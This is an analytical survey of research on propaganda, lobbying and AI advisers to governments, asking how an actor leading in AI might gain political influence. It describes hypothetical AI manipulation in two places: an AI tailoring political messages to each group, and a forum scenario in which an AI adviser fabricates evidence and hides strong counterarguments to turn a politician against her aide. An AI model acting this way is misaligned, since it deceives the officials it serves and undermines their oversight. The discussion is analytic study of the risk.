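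Peisakhin and Rozenas, in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (2018), used differences in the Russian television signal near the border to study Ukraine's 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections. They found that access to Russian channels substantially increased average support for pro-Russian parties and candidates. The effect was largest among people who already leaned towards Russia. The broadcasts were less persuasive, and sometimes counterproductive, among people with strong pro-Western views, so in a strongly pro-Western region they might have reduced the vote for Russia's allies.

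### What helped propaganda succeed

**An audience already inclined to agree** mattered in most of the cases. Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio incited anti-Semitic acts where anti-Semitism had historically been strong, but had the opposite effect where it had been weak. Friendly and hostile listeners heard the same broadcast, so radio propagandists could not avoid provoking some of them. An AI system that talks to people one at a time could do better by seeking out sympathisers and saying nothing political to opponents, or by giving each group a different message. This might reduce the backlash even if the AI were no more eloquent than the broadcasters, at least until people compared what it had told them.

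**Control of the channel** also helped propaganda, because competing sources can undo much of its effect. In 1999, NTV was Russia's only national television channel independent of the government, and only part of the country could receive it. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya found in *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011) that access to NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the arrival of Fox News on American cable systems raised the Republican vote in 2000 by only 0.4 to 0.7 points. NTV's larger audience explains some of the difference, but NTV also offered news that Russia's other channels did not, while Americans already had many sources.

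A company with a popular AI assistant would have a large audience but not usually a monopoly, since its users could still watch television and talk to friends. It would come closer to a monopoly if people began to get most of their news through the assistant, but even then a rival's assistant could offer a competing account, as NTV did in Russia.

**Long exposure** seems to matter most for changing beliefs. The young Germans in the indoctrination study spent up to twelve years under Nazi rule. In Italy, some areas received Silvio Berlusconi's entertainment channels several years before others. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that early access increased the vote for his party when he first ran for office in 1994, and that the effect persisted through five elections. He had no power to coerce viewers, and the early programmes contained almost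 no politics.

The quick successes mostly changed what people did. RTLM incited killing within weeks, and the BBC's effect on the Italian resistance varied with reception from month to month. An AI leader that needs influence before its factories are running would probably have to rely on similar effects. It could try to mobilise existing supporters or tell them when to act, but it would not have time to raise a generation with new beliefs. AI might change beliefs faster if months of daily conversation could replace years of exposure, but none of these cases tests that.

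**The ability to back propaganda with force** is the hardest advantage for an AI leader to reproduce. Germany's government had police and stormtroopers in March 1933, and Rwanda's had soldiers and militias. When these governments broadcast what they would reward or punish, listeners had good reason to believe them.

### Propaganda as a display of strength

Some political scientists think that propaganda can work even when nobody believes it. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), Haifeng Huang argues that authoritarian governments spend so much on propaganda, even when their citizens openly ridicule it, because the expense shows how powerful the government is. A government able to impose a single message on a whole country can probably also suppress a revolt.

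Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that their government is strong enough to crush a revolt, and they will rebel unless they think the chance is at least 60%. If only a strong government can cover every city in posters and make every student attend political classes, people who see this raise their estimate to nearly 100% and stay at home, even if they believe nothing on the posters. If a weak government can run the same campaign, their estimate stays at 50% and they rebel.

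Huang tested the theory with a survey of Chinese university students. Students who had more exposure to state propaganda were not more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it could maintain control and less willing to take part in dissent. These students may have differed from the others in other ways, so propaganda may not explain the result. Huang's later article, *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), reported experiments in which heavy-handed propaganda worsened Chinese citizens' opinion of the government but made them less willing to protest.

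This theory fits RTLM's broadcasts, which told Hutus that the government would protect killers and punish those who refused to kill. It may also explain part of the rapid change in the effect of German radio in 1933, since hearing Hitler on state stations showed listeners that he now governed. But it doesn't explain why Germans who had been children under the Nazis still gave anti-Semitic answers half a century after the regime fell, or why television influenced Berlusconi's early viewers, who had nothing to fear from him. Propaganda can change beliefs as well as display strength, although the clearest examples of lasting change took years.

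If displays of strength account for much of propaganda's past success, an AI leader without the power to use force could expect less from propaganda. A company or foreign government could produce messages as polished as any dictator's, but people would know they could ignore them without being punished. A government that already has police and courts would gain more from the same AI. Amodei's worry about combining propaganda with surveillance is therefore strongest for a state acting against its own citizens, whom it can punish for what the surveillance reveals.

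In Huang's theory, propaganda signals a government's strength because a weak government cannot afford to spread it. Cheap AI propaganda could also weaken that signal, since any government could then fill the internet with flawless messages. Making people attend rallies or repeat slogans would still signal strength, because it takes officials who can enforce orders. The leader in AI might instead show its strength through something its rivals cannot copy, such as a cyberattack or a scientific breakthrough. Foreign officials might then change their decisions because of what they think the AI could do next, even if its messages persuade nobody.

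## Persuading leaders, officials and legislators

Persuading leaders, officials and legislators avoids two obstacles that defeat election campaigns, because there are few people to reach and each has some direct power over the decision. Field experiments have found that politicians change their policies in response to evidence, at least when the policy is cheap and they trust the person presenting it. But in one American legislature, a briefing that worked when a staff member gave it had no detectable effect when an outside advocate did. Whoever holds the AI lead would usually start as an outsider when trying to influence another government.

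### Few targets, each with many advisers

Thirty-four of America's 100 senators can block a treaty. An AI could study every speech, vote and interview by each of them and write a different argument for each, about jobs for one senator and military bases for another. The senators would not have to share the persuader's goals. Politicians also have reason to listen, since they decide on far more subjects than they have time to study.

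On the other hand, staff decide which messages a politician sees, and rival advisers can point out errors that an ordinary voter would miss. A legislator who finds an argument convincing may still vote the other way because her party or her voters would punish her. Officials also hear from interested parties every day, so they have more practice than most people at discounting their claims.

Many decisions need several people's consent. Suppose a policy needs the agreement of four officials who decide independently. If each has a 50% chance of agreeing, the policy has about a 6% chance of going ahead. An AI that raised each official's chance to 70% would raise the policy's chance to about 24%, so it would still usually fail. If a single ruler decided, the same persuasive skill would raise the policy's chance from 50% to 70%.

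### Brazilian mayors and research evidence

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors who attended a 2016 convention run by the national confederation of municipalities. They randomly chose 881 and invited them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

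In the control group, 32% of municipalities sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, which means it persuaded about 15% of the 68.3% that would not otherwise have sent them. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about zero to 21 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Most invited mayors did not attend, so every 100 invitations led only about four more municipalities to send reminders.

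In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores. Many then learned the result of a real study. On average, these officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards that result, much as ordinary people do in the experiments Mercier describes. About a quarter did not change their estimates. There was no sign that officials gave less weight to results that contradicted their earlier views.

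The conditions for persuading the mayors were unusually good. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, they bring in money that mayors want, and mayors have considerable power to introduce them. The mayors trusted the host organisation, and a local instructor led the session with no foreign researchers in the room. An AI company seeking looser regulation, or a foreign state seeking a military base, would have few of these advantages.

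Politicians seem to treat evidence differently on issues that divide parties. Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures on public and private services. The politicians' existing attitudes biased their reading, and more evidence made the bias worse. AI outperformed human debaters largely by supplying more facts, so it might lose much of that advantage with politicians who have firm opinions.

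### The same briefing from a staffer and an advocate

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) tested whether briefing legislators in a southern American state affected their support for bills to help military veterans. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer said he met about 75 legislators on behalf of a legislative caucus. The briefings made legislators about 5 percentage points more likely to publicly support a bill by cosponsoring it, a relative increase of about 60%.

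The following year, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, had two people give the same kind of briefing in that legislature. One was a staffer for its Veterans' Caucus. The other was an advocate for veterans, a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who had interviewed legislators on his own television show. The staffer's briefings raised support for the bills by about 4 points, while the advocate's did not raise it.

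The advocate met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, so he didn't lack access. Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators found the nonpartisan staffer more credible. But only one person played each role, so the staffer may have been better at giving briefings.

In three more experiments in a northern state, a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association sent legislators research on higher-education funding and asked them to tweet their support. None of the three increased public support either. But emails and tweets are a weak test of lobbying, and the proposals were already well advanced. The four experiments therefore do not rule out that lobbyists have influence, particularly when they help draft a bill or decide which bills a committee considers.

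Lobbying can also work through personal contact. Camp and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Grose and colleagues in which lobbying legislators' staff raised the legislators' public support by 12 points. The lobbying worked when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner, but not when they met in the capitol building.

Small effects on legislators can matter much more than small effects on voters. If the staffer's 4 points carried over to votes, briefing all 99 members of the southern chamber would win about four more votes, enough to pass a bill that would otherwise lose by up to seven.

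### Telling politicians what voters want

A persuader can also appeal to a politician's wish to be re-elected. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals before a special legislative session in 2008. They gave half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

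The size of the effect is uncertain. A reanalysis suggested that legislators passed the survey results on to colleagues with similar views, and that the total effect was nearly twice the original estimate. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2017) withdrew that conclusion because of a coding error. With the error corrected, the experiment was too small to establish whether the information had spread.

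Later experiments had less success. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2020), Kalla and Porter invited legislators' offices to view accurate data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did so in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second, and those who looked did not become more accurate, according to a summary by PoliSciData.

If legislators do follow public opinion, a dishonest persuader could try to fake it. Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that wrote much worse than today's systems. The reply rate for the AI-written emails was less than two percentage points lower. The experiment measured replies, not whether legislators changed their minds, but it suggests that AI could imitate a wave of concerned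 constituents.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI can persuade serving politicians or senior officials to change a policy. Estimates of how well AI could persuade them therefore have to combine studies of AI persuading the public with studies of humans persuading politicians.

### Lobbying, money and connections

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), examined 98 issues on which people were lobbying the American federal government. To avoid selecting only famous disputes, the researchers asked lobbyists to name the issue they had worked on most recently (review in the APSA LSS Newsletter, 2010). About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. When advocates succeeded, the change was usually substantial.

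*Lobbying and Policy Change* also finds that resources account for less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. One reason is that both sides often have money. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that the two sides' spending cancels out, even though a few leading interest groups have influence. So the finding doesn't rule out that an advantage opponents cannot match, such as a far more capable AI, could have a large effect.

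The failure rate would matter less to a leading AI company that wanted the government to do nothing. The company might only need to prevent a new tax, a licensing law or a treaty limiting computing power until its factories were running. In the example with four officials, one refusal is enough to stop a policy. Superhuman advice might help the company identify the official who could most easily delay a policy, although a serious accident could suddenly create support for action.

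Money can still help people get meetings. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman report an experiment in which CREDO Action, a liberal organisation seeking support for a ban on a chemical, asked 191 congressional offices to meet with about a dozen of its local members. All of these members had donated to political campaigns, but each email described them as either "local constituents" or "local campaign donors", chosen at random.

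| Most senior person they could meet | Constituents | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 56.7% | 51.6% |

The figures in the top row represent only three offices out of 127 and eight out of 64, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The experiment also doesn't show that the meetings changed anything. Nine legislators later cosponsored the bill, the same proportion of each group.

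Research on professional lobbyists also finds that personal connections are valuable. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) found that when a politician moved to a different committee, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to start lobbying on the new committee's subjects. If they sold only expertise, they would have stayed with the subjects they knew. Politicians of both parties also listened to some experts, but connections raised lobbyists' pay more consistently than expertise did.

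*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. Their revenue fell by 24% when the senator left office, though they presumably knew as much about policy as before. This is strong evidence that clients pay partly for access, but it doesn't show how often access changes a decision.

### Ahmed Chalabi and the Iraq War

Ahmed Chalabi was an Iraqi exile who wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. He led the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an opposition group that began in 1992 with support from the CIA. The CIA lost confidence in him in the mid-1990s, so he cultivated members of Congress, journalists and conservative foreign policy experts instead. In 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made Saddam's removal an aim of American policy and authorised up to $97 million in military aid for the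 opposition.

The INC then supplied American intelligence agencies and newspapers with defectors who told stories of hidden weapons and terrorist training. In 2002 it sent a Senate committee a list of 108 news articles that it said had used its information. Much of the information was false. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that one INC defector was a fabricator, but his claims contributed to the main intelligence estimate that October and to Colin Powell's speech at the United Nations in February 2003.

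Official inquiries disagreed about how much the INC mattered. The presidential commission on intelligence failures, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded in 2005 that INC sources had "a minimal impact on pre-war assessments". It found no evidence that the group had directed Curveball, the defector behind the most influential claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2006 that false information from people linked to the INC had supported key assessments and circulated widely.

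Several of the officials who argued for the Iraq war needed little persuading. Paul Wolfowitz, later the deputy defence secretary, had warned of an Iraqi threat in a Pentagon study in 1979. In January 1998 he and Donald Rumsfeld, the future defence secretary, signed a public letter urging President Clinton to remove Saddam. The Iraq Liberation Act did not lead Clinton to invade. The attacks of September 2001 changed what risks the government would accept, and President Bush asked for war plans that November.

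Chalabi may have had more influence on what people expected to happen after the invasion. As an educated, pro-Western exile, he made it easier to believe that a friendly government could quickly replace Saddam. He and his defectors also gave the war's supporters claims to use against doubters. The war would probably have happened without him, but he may have made it look easier to carry out and to justify.

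His success did not give him lasting influence over Washington or power in Iraq. The United States did not install him as leader, American and Iraqi forces raided his home in May 2004, and his party won no seats in the election of December 2005.

Chalabi's case is partly encouraging for an actor with an AI lead. He made headway despite the CIA's distrust because he could take his case to officials who already agreed with him. In theoretical models, competing advisers protect a decision-maker, but that protection fails if the decision-maker ignores them. An AI could find sympathetic officials and prepare their arguments much faster than Chalabi's Iraqi National Congress did. It would still have needed an event like the September 2001 attacks, and defectors whom officials were willing to believe.

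### Argument, trust and access

The congressional experiment allows a rough estimate of how much access limits persuasion. A persuader with a constituent's access who convinced every legislator or chief of staff he met would win over 2.4% of offices. With a donor's access, he could do equally well by convincing only about one in five of those he met. This estimate assumes that a single round of emails is the only chance of a meeting, which is too pessimistic for a powerful company or state. If it led in AI, it could get many meetings because officials wanted to know what it was building.

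Superhuman skill would help most with **argument**. An AI could write a separate memo for every legislator, anticipate objections from the legislator's staff, and revise the memo within minutes of a new development. Personalisation added little to AI's persuasiveness with the public, but politicians leave long public records that an AI could use to work out their aims. An argument that showed a politician how to achieve her own aims might be more useful to her than a well-phrased appeal. The mayors' response suggests that some officials lack useful information and will act on it when they get it.

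Better arguments would do less to create trust. If the staffer succeeded because legislators considered him nonpartisan, the advocate would not have matched him by being more eloquent. An AI that belongs to a rival state or to a company lobbying for itself would obviously serve its owner's interests, and greater skill might make officials more wary of it. Earning trust through a record of accurate advice would take some of the time that persuasion is supposed to save.

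Superhuman skill could improve **access** indirectly. Whoever leads in AI could hire former officials and have the AI prepare them for meetings, like the coach Kokotajlo imagined. Foreign nationals can't donate to American election campaigns, but foreign governments and companies can hire American lobbyists who already know the people they want to reach. The evidence that AI coaching would help is weak so far, since it barely helped the elite debaters.

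A politician's incentives would be the hardest to change by argument alone. An AI could look for a version of a policy that her party and voters would accept, or it could move from persuasion to bargaining and offer her government something in return. If no acceptable version existed, convincing her that the policy was right might still not change her vote.

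## Governments that rely on another country's AI for advice

A politician who discounts what lobbyists tell her may still trust an AI system that her staff chose, use every day and usually find to be right. If the system is foreign, her government risks adviser dependence, which means relying on another actor's AI for analysis that the government can no longer easily do or check itself.

Dependence would build up in stages. Officials adopt the best system available, which in most countries comes from abroad, and learn to trust it because its advice works. Their ministries then hire fewer analysts, and those who remain get less practice. The supplier, or the government with legal power over it, can then slant the advice, threaten to withdraw the service, or read officials' questions to learn what their government is considering.

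Training can unintentionally bias a model towards some countries, in ways that may or may not suit the supplier. A supplier can also deliberately bias the advice on a single decision. This works only while the client government doesn't notice, unlike a threat to cut off the service, which the client must know about and believe.

### Adoption so far

Thanh Danh's *AI in government?* (2025) reports that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, often asked ChatGPT and a French AI tool for a "second opinion" on policy. He wanted to know what others had done and whether his government should think the opposite, and he said other cabinet members used AI too. UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* reports that after critics objected, his spokesperson said he did not share sensitive information. Earlier in 2025, *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary,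 who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. Both men used foreign AI for advice, but neither depended on it.

OpenAI sells directly to governments. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), its OpenAI for Countries programme, launched in May 2025, offers help building data centres and running localised versions of ChatGPT, and the company presented it as a way to counter China's influence. OpenAI also expected partner countries to invest in Stargate, its data centre project (OpenAI, 2025). The first agreement, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, provides for a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi and Emirati investment in American data centres. The Abu Dhabi site will take years to build, but other agreements need no local construction. In May 2026, OpenAI and Malta announced that all Maltese citizens would get ChatGPT Plus,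 a paid version of the chatbot, along with a course on using AI (OpenAI, 2026).

The American government supports such exports. Under an executive order of July 2025, the Commerce Department selects "full-stack" packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications to promote abroad. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) says the selected packages may get priority in export licensing and referrals for federal financing. One stated aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports that companies had submitted 78 applications by the first deadline. The government also plans a "tech corps" within the Peace Corps to help buyers use AI in public services, according to the Atlantic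 Council's *Allies and partners*.

Chinese suppliers rely more on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a new version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen instead of Meta's Llama. Chinese suppliers have had more trouble getting their hardware adopted abroad. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system using Huawei chips, but her office retracted the remarks about Huawei the next day.

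Many governments say they want "sovereign AI", meaning AI under their own control. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) describes a Stanford report which argues that the sovereign products of Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often leave buyers dependent on these companies. Buyers control where the system runs and which country's laws apply, but not the underlying technology.

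### From a good record to unchecked advice

When an adviser is usually right, checking its advice seems wasteful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking a memo takes ten hours of staff time and that acting on a misleading one does damage equivalent to 500 hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance that a memo is misleading exceeds 2%. After several hundred good memos, a ministry might reasonably estimate a lower chance and stop checking. It would then miss the occasional misleading memo.

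One contributor to the forum LessWrong argued in 2026 that politicians will come to believe almost anything plausible that an AI adviser tells them. He imagined an AI telling a busy politician that her longtime human adviser was secretly undermining her. Over the following month she sees a critical think-tank report, angry emails from voters and signs that the human adviser is neglecting his work. The AI has fabricated some of this evidence and selected the rest. When she asks for the case against the claim, it shows her the weakest counterarguments. She believes the claim because she has ignored the AI's warnings before and regretted it, and because rivals who trust their AI are getting more done than she is.

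Another contributor replied that this describes deference to competence rather than persuasion, and that human technical advisers receive the same deference. They often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and politicians trust them too much or too little, but he said this has not destroyed any democracy. He expected serious trouble only if officials could no longer follow the issues even with help from competing advisers. The first contributor answered that a human adviser influences only a few decision-makers, who still judge for themselves whether to trust him, while an AI might serve a whole government and choose what each official reads.

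The politician changes her decision either way, whether she was persuaded or merely deferred, but the objection does show that the imagined case requires the AI to shape the think tank's report, the voters' emails and the politician's own research at the same time. A foreign supplier would rarely control so much, and opposition parties, newspapers and domestic lobbies all have reasons to dispute bad advice. They can do little about advice they never see, so the risk is greatest on secret or highly technical subjects such as military intelligence.

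Officials already pass on AI errors without checking them. In late 2025, police in the English West Midlands supported barring fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match, and their report cited an earlier match in Britain that never took place. The chief constable later told MPs that the invented match came from Microsoft's Copilot, an American AI assistant. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect a mistaken assumption in a confidential economic forecast than an invented football match.

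Evidence that relying on AI shrinks expertise comes mainly from other fields. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may explain the drop. If AI was the cause, skills can weaken within months, although a ministry would take longer to lose experts who retire and are not replaced.

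### Whether a tilted assistant moves its user

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The suggestions affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

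Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues confirmed this in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants, described in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Warning participants about the bias did not protect them from this shift.

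The habit of responding to suggestions may explain part of the effect. Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, analysed 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 writers. Judging the AI's suggestions took effort that writers would otherwise have spent developing their own ideas. Because they could always edit the text, they felt in full control and did not notice the AI's influence. An official who edits an AI's draft memo is in much the same position.

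An experiment by Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, comes closer to government work. They asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor dividing funds among four services. Participants proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then submitted a final version. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the chatbots to be liberal or conservative. The table shows the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points, when the chatbot's politics opposed the participant's.

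| Service | Democrats with a conservative chatbot | Republicans with a liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |

Four of these eight shifts, including both for education, differed from those in the neutral group by more than chance would readily explain. About 54% of the people who had a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but it seemed to influence them as much as those who didn't. The biased chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one and differed mainly in what they emphasised, such as security or equality, so a fact-checker might find no errors in a biased memo.

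Fisher and colleagues used an old model, GPT-3.5, and measured only immediate effects. Those effects would have little time to fade if an official asked for advice just before deciding. But officials know their subjects better than the participants did and have colleagues who would question an odd budget.

Deliberate instructions to a model seem to sway people far more than its ordinary leanings do. In an experiment reported in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025), voters who discussed a policy with an AI moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards its political position. They moved over 10 points further when the model had been told to argue for one side than when it had not, and these instructions accounted for the average effect.

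### Which countries the models favour

A ministry might assume that an American model favours America and a Chinese model favours China. The evidence for this is mixed.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave small models from seven developers short accounts of disputes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They tested each model before and after post-training. With one exception among the seven, post-training made Chinese developers' models more favourable to China and Western developers' models less favourable. The change was largest in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose preference for China rose from the equivalent of a 46% chance of choosing China over its opponent to about 95%. The other three Chinese models ended up close to neutral or somewhat unfavourable to China, so Qwen's strong preference for China was not typical of the Chinese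 models.

Models' ratings of a policy also depend on who supports it. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) had four models rate economic and security policies described as supported by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini gave identical policies lower scores when the supporter was China or Russia. For the Chinese model DeepSeek, this difference was clear only when it also had to justify its score. A ministry that used these models to compare an American and a Chinese offer might therefore get advice that favoured the American one. That advice could still be sound, because the models' explanations included risks such as surveillance, which can depend on who is making the offer.

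Models show a very different pattern when they judge the text of a proposal without such cues. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had the same four model families vote on 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly had adopted, and estimated their positions with a statistical method political scientists use to compare countries' voting records. For the years since 2001, all four were further from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council, and DeepSeek was closest to France. Chupilkin points out that many resolutions state principles that are easy to support, such as a right to food, while governments may vote against them for legal or strategic reasons.

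Other studies find biases that do not follow the developer's nationality. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, compared four models' answers with Security Council records. The models, including a Chinese one, generally portrayed China and Russia as more obstructive, and the Western powers as more supportive, than they were in the records. In Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues' *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), some models recommended significantly more escalation in military crises than others. Many of the models recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

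An AI leader therefore couldn't rely on a model's ordinary biases to serve its foreign policy. It would have to slant the advice on purpose, and no public evidence shows that a supplier has done this to a foreign government. Suppliers do have the technical means, because a supplier that can adapt its model for one country could also adapt it to give that country misleading advice. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) discusses adapting models to local laws and cultural norms.

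Clumsy tampering with an AI is easy to notice. In May 2025 someone at Elon Musk's company xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, which then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours. A slight change of emphasis in an AI's advice to one finance ministry would be much less conspicuous, and far fewer people would read it.

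### Cutting off a client and reading its questions

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how a state can gain power from networks that other countries rely on. Global finance and communications run through a few central hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it or cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. After the September 11 attacks, the United States obtained records from SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments, to trace terrorist funds. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Few states can do this, because it requires both legal authority over a hub and agencies able to exploit it.

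The US government showed in June 2026 that it can cut off foreign access to frontier AI. On 12 June, citing national security, it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's statement in Willison's *13th June 2026*. To comply, Anthropic turned the models off for all its customers, including Americans (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios report reposted by Ya Libnan.

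The cut-off took effect within hours and required no new factories, as the argument for a fast route to influence implies. But Washington does not appear to have demanded political concessions in return for restoring access, so the episode does not show that its ability to withdraw AI wins it influence. The clients also had alternatives. Anthropic's other models still worked, and the European Commission had access to an OpenAI model for cybersecurity. While the Commission was seeking access to Mythos, its spokesman said EU legislation was "not up for negotiation".

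A supplier that cuts off access also weakens its own position. Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reports that the cut-off led European leaders to call for their own frontier models. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that few people would invest in American AI that Washington could switch off, according to 24 Kanal's *Цей наказ Трампа налякав світ*. At a G7 summit, leaders discussed guaranteed access for "trusted partners", who would be expected to use the models to strengthen their cybersecurity and counter competitors such as China. This arrangement could give Washington more lasting influence than a cut-off, since the partners would have a reason to stay aligned with it.

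If the AI's supplier reads a client government's questions, the client may never find out. A ministry that asks how it could manage if trade talks failed reveals its outside option, even if it shares no secret documents. Storing the data in its own country gives limited protection, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows courts to demand data that American companies control abroad.

Such an arrangement can last for decades, as it did with Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the firm and had its machines rigged so that they could read the messages. Some clients grew suspicious, and Iran arrested one of the firm's salesmen in 1992, but the CIA kept the firm until 2018. The operation gave Washington information about other governments rather than control over their decisions, though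 such information can be very useful in a negotiation.

### Advisers with troops, with loans and with neither

Britain controlled Egypt through advisers after its army occupied the country in 1882. Egypt kept its ruler, the khedive, and its ministers, but British officials worked alongside the ministers in the main departments. In January 1884 the British government told its representative in Cairo, Evelyn Baring, that ministers who refused to follow British advice on important questions must lose their posts. The prime minister, Sharif Pasha, opposed a British demand to abandon the Sudan and resigned within days. When a new khedive replaced his prime minister without British approval in 1893, Britain forced him to accept a compromise candidate and reinforced its garrison. The ministers were obeying an occupying army, so their compliance is poor evidence of what an adviser can achieve through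 expertise.

Between 1923 and 1931, the Princeton economist Edwin Kemmerer led financial missions to Colombia, Chile, Ecuador, Bolivia and Peru (Paul Drake, *The Money Doctor in the Andes*, 1989). He recommended central banks, the gold standard and stricter control of public spending, and most of the governments quickly turned his proposals into law. They had invited him partly because his approval would reassure the New York banks they hoped to borrow from. Foreign lending then collapsed in the Depression, and all five countries had left the gold standard by the end of 1932, but many of the central banks and audit offices survived.

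Kemmerer had less success in China, which had defaulted on much of its foreign debt and had little prospect of new loans. His 1929 mission proposed a currency based on gold, but the government never introduced it. Civil conflict and the cost of acquiring gold would have made the plan difficult anyway, so the lack of loans may not have been decisive.

Foreign advisers greatly influenced Japan's institutions after 1868 but did not control its government, which could reject any proposal it disliked. Japan hired thousands of foreign engineers, teachers and officials, drawing on different countries for different fields. Gustave Boissonade, a French jurist, spent about a decade drafting a civil code, but parliament postponed it in 1892, and Japan instead adopted a code by Japanese jurists who drew heavily on German law.

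An AI supplier has more leverage than Boissonade had, because it could withdraw its advice from every ministry at once. It may also have leverage similar to Kemmerer's loans, since the American export programme can help buyers obtain finance. It lacks the means Britain used to remove a minister who refused. The historical cases suggest that advice alone has the most effect when it serves the client's own aims, and that a supplier with different aims needs either secrecy or control over something the client fears losing.

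### How a client can protect itself

Using several suppliers makes a cut-off less damaging and lets officials compare answers. Kristersson, for example, has used an American and a French tool. Two American suppliers would offer less protection, because one government could order both to stop. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, since Choi and colleagues found similar biases in American, French and Chinese models.

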